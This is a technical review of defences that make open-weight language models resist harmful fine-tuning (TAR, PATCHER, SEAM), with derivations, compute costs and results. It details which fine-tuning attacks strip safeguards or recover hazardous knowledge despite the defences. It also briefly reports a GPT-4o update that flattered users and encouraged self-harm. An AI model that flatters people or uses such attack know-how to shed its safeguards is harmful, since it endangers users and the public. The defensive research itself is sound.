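# Weight-space and activation-space defences for open-weight language models: computational cost and theory

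## What the attacker can do, and where a defence can act

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Developers usually train safeguards into such a model before release, so that it refuses harmful requests or lacks some dangerous knowledge. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on harmful data that removes those safeguards or restores that knowledge. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents in fees undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

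Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to alter a language model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, takes longer or ruins the model. These fall roughly into two families. Weight-space defences focus on the weights and how an attacker's training would change them. Activation-space defences reshape the vectors the model computes in its layers when it processes harmful text. The families differ in how much computation they need and in what researchers have been able to prove about them.

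### The order of play

The developer acts only once, before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the attacker then controls every later update, including how long to keep training. The attacker also chooses an attack after seeing the defended weights, and the developer has no access to the attacker's data.

A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model after release. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI has no reliable way to recall. Nobody can centrally monitor the copies of an open-weight model either, and users can switch off any filter that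 ships with it, so any protection that survives has to be in the weights themselves.

Not all attackers have this much access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels: planting bad examples in someone else's training data, reading and editing the weights directly, distributing a tampered add-on, and submitting data to a company's fine-tuning service. Open weights give the attacker direct access. Some published defences were designed for fine-tuning services, where the provider also supervises the later training. Developers of open-weight models can use only the parts of those defences that can be applied before release.

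The usual threat model limits the attacker only in how much computation they can pay for. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who can pay for, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning but not a significant fraction of the computation that produced the model. An attacker with that larger budget could train a model from scratch without safeguards, and no change to the released weights would stop them. Within the budget, the attacker chooses the data, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate and the number of steps.

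### Weights, gradients and curvature

A network with two weights, u and w, is enough to show the quantities involved. The network multiplies its input x by w to get an internal value, or activation, z = wx, and then multiplies z by u to get the output. If the correct output is zero, we can measure the error by the loss L = ½(uwx)². With x = 1, u = 1 and w = 2, the activation, the output and the loss are all 2.

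The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Here the slopes are uw² = 4 for u and u²w = 2 for w. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1 the weights become 0.6 and 1.8, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.58. Training a language model repeats this step over billions of weights, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A gradient evaluation, which computes one gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass over a batch of text, is a convenient unit of compute.

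Zloczower and colleagues define harmful loss as the average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and capability loss as the same quantity on tasks that measure general ability. The attacker wants to lower the harmful loss without raising the capability loss, because an incoherent model is of little use even if it complies with every request.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which show how each slope changes as each weight moves. At the starting point above, its rows are (4, 4) and (4, 1). Large entries mean that the loss surface curves sharply, so whoever is training has to take smaller steps. Several weight-space defences try to exploit this.

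The Hessian of a real model is too large to store, because n weights give n² entries. A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up about 128 exabytes at two bytes each, while the weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that half still takes up about 64 exabytes.

Most methods need only the product of the Hessian with a vector v, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction v. If v is the unit vector along u, this Hessian-vector product is the first column of the matrix, (4, 4). The column can be estimated from gradients alone. Raising u from 1 to 1.01 gives a new gradient of (4.04, 2.0402). Subtracting the old gradient and dividing by 0.01 gives (4, 4.02), which is close to the true column. This estimate requires two gradient evaluations and does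 not require computing the matrix.

Software can also compute the product exactly. A gradient is computed through a chain of simple operations, so a program can differentiate that computation along the direction v. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, traces the technique to a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter and notes that the amount of computation grows in proportion to n, even though the matrix has n² entries. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts found that one product generally takes two to four times as long as a gradient and two to three times the memory, although two of the networks took four to five times as long in the PyTorch library. The benchmark used modest image and text networks on a single graphics processor, so these multiples are only a rough guide for today's language models.

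### Two families, by where the objective is written

Most defences are themselves training runs, in which the developer adjusts the weights to minimise an objective. The family a defence belongs to depends on what its objective contains.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a defence called PATCHER, gives a clear weight-space objective. A(θ) denotes the weights that result when an attacker fine-tunes θ. The defender looks for the θ that minimises the rate at which A(θ) complies with harmful requests, while keeping θ's usefulness at or above a minimum. This counts as weight-space because the objective includes the attacker's updates, through A. An objective also counts as weight-space if it constrains the harmful gradient or the Hessian, because these describe how further training would change the weights.

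Activation-space objectives do not model an attacker's fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) runs harmful text through the model, collects the activations and penalises them for differing from random noise. The noise term does not include a learning rate, a number of steps or an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) pushes activations on hazardous text along a chosen direction and keeps the model close to its original state on benign text.

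Weight-space and activation-space defences both change the weights. The model computes its activations from its weights, so the only lasting way to alter z = wx for a given x is to alter w. In either case, the attacker downloads a file of weights and trains it in the same way. To build an activation-space defence, the defender calculates ordinary gradients of a penalty on activations, whereas a weight-space defence requires the defender to work out how the attacker's training would unfold.

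Several methods combine weight-space and activation-space defences. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates attacks on the weights, but it preserves the model's abilities with a term that keeps activations on benign text near their starting values. Representation noising includes a term that raises the model's prediction loss on harmful text. Its designers also motivate the method with an argument about training trajectories, but this doesn't affect how the noise term is classified, because the definition depends on the objective and the term doesn't refer to trajectories.

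A defence's family also does not determine how it is meant to work. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by the form of their loss, and one common form appears in both families. It trains the model to keep its safe behaviour under the worst disturbance within a bounded set. The disturbance can be to the activations, as in Vaccine, or to the weights, as in sharpness-aware unlearning.

### Four meanings of "second-order"

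Weight-space defences are often called "second-order", meaning that they use curvature somewhere. They differ greatly in where they use it, and the compute they need varies accordingly.

A defender can compute the exact curvature of the attacker's loss only in small settings. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who trains a linear classifier on top of a frozen linear feature extractor θ, with a squared-error loss. The Hessian is θᵀKθ, and the defender computes the matrix K once from the harmful inputs. The size of K depends on the number of input features, so the defender can write out the Hessian in full and control its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space in different directions).

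On a language model, a defender can estimate curvature from differences of gradients, as in the step from 1 to 1.01 above. SEAM, the defence of Wang and colleagues, trains the model so that its harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions. Optimising this objective means differentiating the gradients, which introduces Hessian terms. SEAM approximates these terms with differences between gradients at slightly shifted weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the shift, but warn that a very small shift makes the calculation numerically unstable. BECON, from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), uses similar differences together with an approximate Hessian built from gradients.

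TAR and PATCHER have second-order objectives but compute only first-order quantities. Suppose that the simulated attack is a single step, θ′ = θ − ηg(θ), where g is the gradient of the attacker's loss and η is the learning rate. The defender wants to lower some loss D at the attacked weights θ′. By the chain rule, the gradient of D(θ′) with respect to the original weights is

(I − ηH) ∇D(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the attacker's loss. An attack of many steps contributes one such factor per step. TAR and PATCHER drop the factors and use ∇D(θ′) alone, as though the attack had shifted the weights by a fixed amount. In the two-weight example the factor has rows (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.9), so leaving it out would change the update considerably. The omission matters less when the learning rate is small and the attack short.

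A defence can also use curvature only in its proof. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least a certain multiple of the largest singular value of a single weight matrix. Their defence, SpecDef, enlarges chosen weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the output. The theorem links the larger matrices to higher curvature, but the procedure computes no derivatives.

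### What a defence has to deliver

A defence must keep the model safe after an attack while preserving its general abilities. Safety alone is trivial to achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise gives strong resistance but makes the model useless. The model should also remain trainable on harmless tasks, since adapting a model to one's own purposes is a large part of why people download open weights.

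*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which set out these conditions formally, treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected. The paper still considers trainability desirable, because ordinary users have a reason to remove the defence if it blocks harmless training. It lists generalisation as a further condition, meaning that the defence must hold against harmful examples the defender did not use. Safety after attack already includes this condition, since the attacker picks the data.

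Researchers measure that safety in two main ways. For refusals, they count how often the attacked model complies with harmful requests, or grade how useful its answers are. For dangerous knowledge, the standard test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, by Li and colleagues. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity have four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. One version of the paper reports 4,157 questions and calls its unlearning method CUT. Later work, such as *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reports 3,668, and the method now usually goes by the name RMU.

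Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all correctly answered 405 of the biology questions (31.81%) from the answer options alone, leaving 868 that test knowledge better. A model can therefore score above the 25% expected from random guessing on the full biology set without knowing much biology.

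### Resistance and guarantees

Let f be a measure of harmfulness and φ the highest level the defender will accept. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls resistance strong if f stays at or below φ however long the attacker trains, and weak if crossing φ takes at least a stated number of training steps. Weak resistance is enough when the attacker cannot train for that many steps.

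An experiment cannot establish strong resistance, because it runs for a limited time and shows only how a defence held up against the attacks tried. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models by training for longer than usual. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it was at release, though in a few only slightly. Resistance at one training budget did not reliably predict resistance at a larger one.

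A guarantee is a proved bound on every attack in a stated class, so its value depends on both the class and the bound. A theorem about gradient descent, for example, does not cover an attacker who uses Newton's method, which corrects for curvature. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model. If so, no guarantee can cover unlimited training. They think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

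How much harder a defence must make training depends on who is doing the training. Rosati and colleagues separate a "safety regime", where the worry is accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A defence that multiplies the necessary training steps by ten may be adequate against accidents, but it achieves very little against an attacker who can pay for those steps. Rosati and colleagues also write that no earlier method of resisting training came with theoretical guarantees.

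## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks: TAR and PATCHER

One way to prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning is to rehearse the attack before release. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, sees where the weights end up, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same training would lead somewhere less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues write the objective that such defences share as

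L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′).

Here θ′ denotes the weights after a simulated attack on θ. L_align keeps the released model safe and capable, R penalises outcomes the developer does not want after an attack, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Peter Henderson and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They applied it to BERT, a small language model used mainly for classifying text. MLAC largely prevented BERT from learning to identify people's gender, while leaving it able to classify their professions. The penalty was the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, so the defender tried to raise the loss that the attacker had tried to lower. MLAC adapts meta-learning, which usually searches for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, to find weights from which it learns one particular task badly.

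### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies the idea to models that generate text. Tamirisa and colleagues first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist fine-tuning. They use their own activation-space method, Random Mapping, to restrict hazardous knowledge. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to line up with those vectors in every layer. A second loss term preserves the model's ability to predict benign text.

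The second stage has 750 rounds, each of which begins with a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps from the current weights. The developer draws each attack from a small set. For biosecurity, the set has six attacks, which combine three arrangements of training data with two learning rates.

The developer pauses the attack at intervals, for example every four steps, and measures a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text not used in the attack. Each pause counts as the end of a shorter attack, so one fine-tuning run simulates many attacks. The developer then returns to the weights from before the attack and updates them using the average gradient of the tamper-resistance losses combined with the gradient of a retain loss, which keeps the model's predictions and activations on benign text close to what they were. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, the tamper-resistance gradient has four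 times the weight of the retain gradient.

### The gradient through an attack

The developer measures the loss at the end of the attack but has to change the weights at the start. Call the starting weights θ₀, and suppose that the attacker uses plain gradient descent for K steps:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηg(θₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

The Jacobian of one attack step (the matrix of derivatives of the new weights θₖ₊₁ with respect to the old weights θₖ) is I − ηHₖ, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at θₖ. The identity matrix I is there because a small change in θₖ carries over directly to θₖ₊₁, and −ηHₖ is there because the change also alters the gradient that the attacker uses for the step. The Jacobian of the whole attack is the product of the one-step Jacobians, with the latest step on the left.

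By the chain rule, the gradient of a final loss D(θ_K) with respect to θ₀ is the transpose of that Jacobian times ∇D(θ_K). Hessians are symmetric, so transposing the product only reverses its order:

∇D(θ_K) with respect to θ₀ = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηH_{K−1}) ∇D(θ_K).

A program can compute this from right to left with one Hessian-vector product per attack step, but it needs the weights from every step, in reverse order. For a 64-step attack on a model with 8 billion parameters, storing those copies at two bytes per weight would take about a terabyte.

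TAR treats the attack's displacement δ as a constant, so it drops all of these factors and keeps only ∇D(θ₀ + δ).

In the two-weight network from earlier, this reverses the update to one of the weights. Two attack steps at a learning rate of 0.1 take the weights (u, w) from (1, 2) to (0.6, 1.8) and then to about (0.41, 1.74). The defender wants the loss after those two steps to be as high as possible. The gradient of the loss at the end of the attack is about (1.22, 0.29), so following it would raise both weights. The exact gradient, with both factors included, is about (0.45, −0.30), so the defender should raise u but lower w. A larger w makes the slope for u steeper, and the attacker's first step then brings u closer to zero.

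The approximation still helps in this example. The two gradients are about 46 degrees apart, so a small step along the approximate one raises the loss after the attack, though by less than an equally long step along the exact one. In practice, TAR's simulated attacks use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to past gradients, so the exact factors would be more complicated than I − ηHₖ.

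### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

MLAC's penalty works poorly on models that generate text. The attacker's loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. This probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss has no upper limit and training to maximise it can diverge. Capping the loss prevents divergence, but Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the defended model's loss was very high in the first few steps of a simulated attack and low in the later ones, so an attacker could overcome the defence by continuing to train.

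TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its entropy is highest, at ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76, when every token is equally likely. The correct token then has a probability of 1/128,256, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also 11.76. With this objective, the defended model eventually kept its entropy high at every step of the simulated attack.

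The upper limit on entropy does not fully explain the difference, because the cross-entropy objective was also capped. One possible reason is that a model can reach high cross-entropy by being confident about the wrong tokens, which a few steps of training on the right ones can correct. Tamirisa and colleagues support their choice with experiments but do not prove that it should work. They also adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, with a cap on the loss. That model answered 50.6% of the biosecurity questions correctly after attack, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and had less general knowledge before the attack.

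The effect lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model trained with LLMU, a different unlearning method, recovered the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations delayed the fall in the attacker's loss. Zloczower and colleagues regard this dependence as a basic weakness of such defences, since nothing enforces the protection beyond the attacks the developer simulated.

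Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected their results for long attacks. Outside researchers had found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's data. The cause was a software default that had made the test orders a subset of the training orders. After the correction, the loss still stayed high for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks, but varied more after that.

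### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Each attack lasted 500 steps. The table compares TAR with the undefended model and with RMU, the activation-space unlearning method from the WMDP paper. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, excluding subjects related to the restricted domain. All values are percentages.

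| Domain | Model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
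| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU and TAR have similar WMDP scores before the attacks. Afterwards, RMU's score is almost back to the undefended level, while TAR's stays much closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

The 26 attacks behind the biosecurity average of 35.2% fell into two groups. In the scores Tamirisa and colleagues report, 18 attacks left TAR's accuracy between 24% and 30%, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The most successful attack therefore recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The eight attacks differed from the simulated ones in their optimiser, learning rate or learning-rate schedule, or trained a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. However, some other attacks with unfamiliar settings failed. An attacker can try several configurations and keep the best result, so the worst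 case is more informative than the average.

Developers can close some of these gaps by training against the relevant attacks, but they have to think of those attacks before release. An earlier version of TAR was weak against two-stage attacks that combined benign and hazardous data. Adding a short simulation of such an attack to the training set lowered the score after those attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%.

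TAR considerably reduces general ability. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by 12.6 percentage points in the biosecurity model and by an average of 10.6 points across the three domains. A developer can make this drop smaller by accepting less tamper resistance. When the tamper-resistance and retain gradients had equal weight, the biosecurity model answered 62.5% of general knowledge questions correctly, but its average WMDP score after attack rose to 39.9%.

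When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is then the attacker's responsibility. The same loss could affect an ordinary user whose training data happens to contain hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless data did work in their test. Training the biosecurity model on economics raised its accuracy on that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

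For refusals, TAR replaces entropy with a preference loss, which trains the attacked model to favour refusals over harmful answers. The results were weaker. Averaged over five attacks, each using 541 harmful examples, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 72.5%, and a version defended with Representation Rerouting, another activation-space method, with 84.8%. TAR's improvement over the original model after fine-tuning was moderate, and it made the released model less safe. Before any attack, the TAR model complied with 31.4% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 14.7% for the original. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score on MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3.

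### Separating the two parts of TAR

TAR combines an activation-space safeguard with weight-space training. Tamirisa and colleagues tested each part alone, which allows a direct comparison of the two families of defence on the same model and hazardous subject. The values are again percentages for biosecurity.

| Training | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
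|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks alone | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random Mapping removed almost all of the measured knowledge from the released model, but attacks recovered most of it. Adding simulated attacks to the training lowered the score after attack from 61.6% to 35.2%. Training with simulated attacks but without Random Mapping gave practically the same score, 35.5%.

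However, the model trained only on simulated attacks scored 47.3% before any attack. Fine-tuning then lowered its score on the hazardous questions on average, so an attacker would do better to use the model unmodified. The activation-space part of TAR makes the model safe at release, and the weight-space part preserves that safety during an attack. The activation-space method tested here was Random Mapping, and others may resist fine-tuning better.

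### PATCHER reuses a longer attack

Each update in TAR requires a new simulated attack, so a longer attack increases the compute needed for every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reduces this compute by using the result of one attack for many updates. Its method, PATCHER, alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, the developer fine-tunes the current weights θ on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total displacement δ, called the attack vector. In the second, the developer takes 1,000 training steps using the loss

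αL₊(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L₊(θ),

where L₊ is the prediction loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The first term trains the model to answer safely with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to do so without. The developer then runs a new attack from the updated weights. The main experiments repeat this cycle 15 times, which works out at 0.3 attack steps per defence update, compared with 64 in TAR.

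PATCHER treats δ as a constant, as TAR does. TAR's knowledge version is designed to make the attacked model's predictions uninformative, while PATCHER is designed to keep the model refusing. PATCHER includes no term that raises the loss on harmful answers, yet this loss remained higher during simulated attacks than in a model with ordinary refusal training.

A larger α, which sets the balance between the two terms, gave more resistance, but at α = 1 the training became unstable and could produce a model that wrote incoherent answers. A parallel version runs the attack and defence stages at the same time, using attack vectors computed from slightly outdated weights. Its results were similar on most of the tests.

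### Two bounds on the gradient error

The PATCHER paper proves two propositions about how far its approximate gradient ĝ can be from g*, the exact gradient through the simulated attack. The relative error is σ = ‖ĝ − g*‖ / ‖g*‖. If σ is below 1, a small enough gradient-descent step using ĝ still lowers the defender's loss after the attack.

The first proposition concerns an attack that is longer than the simulated one. The simulation lasts T_train steps and the real attack lasts T_test steps, with the same data and learning rate η, and both use plain gradient descent. The constants M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's loss and the defender's loss. From step T_train to step T_test, the attacker's gradient must be at most G times as large as the defender's. The learning rate must also be below both 1/M₋ and 1/(M₊G). To first order in η,

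σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)].

The second term comes from the difference in length between the simulated and real attacks, and it disappears if they are equally long. The first term comes from dropping the factors I − ηHₖ and remains even then. In the proof, each factor shrinks a vector to no less than 1 − ηM₋ times its length, which limits how much the factors can change the gradient over the whole attack.

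These terms can be large. The paper's standard attack has 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Even with a simulation of the same length, the full bound is below 1 only if M₋ is less than about 35. For a model with sharper curvature, the proposition would not guarantee that the approximate gradient points in a useful direction, though the gradient might still do so.

The second proposition concerns reuse. Suppose that the simulated and real attacks both last T steps, and that the developer has taken k defence steps since computing δ. Under similar smoothness conditions,

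σ ≤ B + η²M₋M₊Tk + O(η³),

where B is the error from the dropped factors and does not depend on k. Reuse adds only a second-order term because the attack vector changes slowly as the defender moves the weights, and each defence step moves them only slightly. To leading order, B is ηM₋T, so the error from reuse is ηM₊k times as large as B. With η = 10⁻⁵ and k = 1,000, this ratio is M₊/100.

The experiments agree with the general direction of both results. PATCHER was not robust when its simulated attacks lasted 50 steps. Its robustness improved quickly as the attacks were lengthened to 300 steps, with smaller gains after that. Raising the number of updates per attack vector from 200 to 500 changed the rate of harmful answers by at most about two percentage points on each of three benchmarks. At 1,000 updates the rate rose more clearly, for example from 11.0% to 18.2% on one benchmark.

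Both propositions are about the accuracy of a training gradient. They do not bound how harmful the model can become after an attack, so they do not guarantee resistance. They also assume plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

### How PATCHER performed

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than the one in TAR's experiments. The attacker fine-tuned all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, then graded its answers to three collections of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that received the highest harmfulness score. Vaccine and Booster are defences that train a model to withstand small changes to its activations or weights.

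| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER did best on all three. Ordinary refusal training, which includes no special defence against fine-tuning, came second, ahead of the other specialised defences.

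TAR's very poor scores may partly be due to how PATCHER's designers ran it. They gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4.0, while Tamirisa and colleagues report using 0.1 for refusals. They also used a batch size of 4 instead of 64 for the simulated attacks. The comparison on Llama-3-8B avoids this problem because it uses the checkpoint that Tamirisa and colleagues released. On that model, TAR beat ordinary refusal training on two of the three benchmarks. PATCHER beat TAR on all three, but it gave harmful answers to 56.4% of the AdvBench requests, about three times its rate on the smaller model.

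The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the grader. On average across the three benchmarks, Qwen3-Max classified 20.9% of PATCHER's answers as fully harmful, against 51.1% for ordinary refusal training. With four other language models as graders, PATCHER still came first, but its lead over refusal training was only three to six percentage points. Human labels give some support to the original grader. A student judged 137 of 650 answers harmful and Qwen3-Max flagged 139, but the two often disagreed about which ones.

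Other attacks weakened the defence. When the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset (Toxic-DPO), PATCHER gave harmful answers to 71.4% of AdvBench requests, close to the 76.1% for ordinary refusal training. At one higher learning rate, it gave harmful answers to an average of 64.4% of requests across the three benchmarks, compared with 79.9% for ordinary refusal training. Against an attack that began with preference training, it did about as well as ordinary refusal training. The PATCHER paper suggests adding more learning rates, optimisers and losses to the simulated attacks.

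## Making harmful training damage the model: SEAM

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can target either property. Zloczower and colleagues call a defence "anchoring" if it tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, as TAR and PATCHER do. They call a defence "self-destruction" if it allows harmful training but makes that training ruin the model's general ability.

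SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, is mainly a self-destructive defence. Henderson and colleagues had already used the term "self-destructing" for models trained with MLAC, but MLAC only made one task hard to learn. SEAM is meant to make each training step that lowers the loss on harmful text raise the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker who trains the model enough to get harmful answers should end up with a model that cannot write coherent answers.

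### The objective

SEAM combines the harmful loss, written ℓₐ here, with two others. The refusal loss ℓᵣ uses the same harmful requests paired with refusals, which GPT-4o wrote. The benign loss ℓ_b uses ordinary requests and answers. If gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the harmful and benign losses, the developer minimises

L(θ) = −log ℓₐ(θ) + αℓᵣ(θ) + β cos(gₐ(θ), g_b(θ)).

The cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it pushes the gradients towards opposite directions.

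The first term raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker needs more steps to lower it, and each step damages the model further. The gradient of this term is −gₐ/ℓₐ, so the logarithm weakens the gradient as the harmful loss grows, which helps keep the released model intact. The second term trains the model to refuse.

No term directly keeps the benign loss low. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved general ability better than training on ordinary text. They suggest that the refusal term counteracts the first term and so stabilises the model's activations on harmful requests. By default, α is 1 and β is 0.01.

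### Opposed gradients in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights, a harmful gradient of (3, 4) and a benign gradient of (−4, −3). Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine between them is −24/25 = −0.96. One step of gradient descent on harmful text, at a learning rate of 0.01, moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). To first order, each loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with this movement, so the harmful loss falls by 0.25 and the benign loss rises by 0.24.

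If the benign gradient were (4, −3), at right angles to the harmful one, the same step would leave the benign loss unchanged. If it were (4, 3), the step would lower the benign loss by 0.24, so harmful training would improve the model's general ability.

An attacker could try to protect the model by training on ordinary tasks at the same time. If the two losses have equal weight, the step becomes (0.01, −0.01) and each loss falls by only 0.01, so the attacker progresses 25 times more slowly than before. If the gradients were exactly opposed, no small step could lower both losses.

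For a learning rate η and cosine c, the benign loss changes by −ηc‖gₐ‖‖g_b‖ in each step. The damage therefore depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them, but the cosine term controls only the angle. If the benign gradient is short, each step does little damage even when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The objective also constrains the angle only at the defender's own weights. Both gradients change as the attacker moves the weights, so they could stop opposing each other partway through an attack.

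### Why the Hessian appears

To minimise the cosine, the developer needs to know how it changes with the weights. Moving the weights by a small vector v changes the harmful gradient gₐ by Hₐv, where Hₐ is the Hessian of the harmful loss. Only the part of Hₐv at right angles to gₐ can change the cosine, because the part along gₐ changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

Let ḡₐ and ḡ_b be the two gradients scaled to length 1. The vector dₐ = ḡ_b − cḡₐ is the part of ḡ_b at right angles to gₐ, and d_b = ḡₐ − cḡ_b is the corresponding part of ḡₐ. Adding the effects of turning each gradient gives

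∇cos(gₐ, g_b) = Hₐdₐ/‖gₐ‖ + H_b d_b/‖g_b‖.

The formula contains two Hessian-vector products, which SEAM estimates from differences between gradients. For a small number ε,

gₐ(θ + εdₐ) ≈ gₐ(θ) + εHₐdₐ.

Solving this for Hₐdₐ, and doing the same for the benign loss, gives the full estimate:

(1/ε) × { [gₐ(θ + εdₐ) − gₐ(θ)]/‖gₐ‖ + [g_b(θ + εd_b) − g_b(θ)]/‖g_b‖ }.

This takes four gradient evaluations, and the other two terms of the objective bring the total to six per update.

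### The error bound and the size of the shift

Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true gradient of the cosine by at most

(ε/2) × (ρₐ/‖gₐ‖ + ρ_b/‖g_b‖) + O(ε²).

The constants ρₐ and ρ_b bound how quickly the two Hessians change near θ. If a Hessian were constant, the difference between gradients would give the Hessian-vector product exactly. Otherwise, the error in the harmful gradient difference is at most about ½ρₐε²‖dₐ‖², and dividing by ε leaves an error proportional to ε.

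The squared length of dₐ is 1 − c². The theorem replaces this factor with 1, its largest possible value, but keeping it gives a tighter bound. At a cosine of c = −0.96, the factor is about 0.08, so the estimate becomes more accurate as the gradients approach opposite directions. Short gradients loosen the bound because it divides by their lengths.

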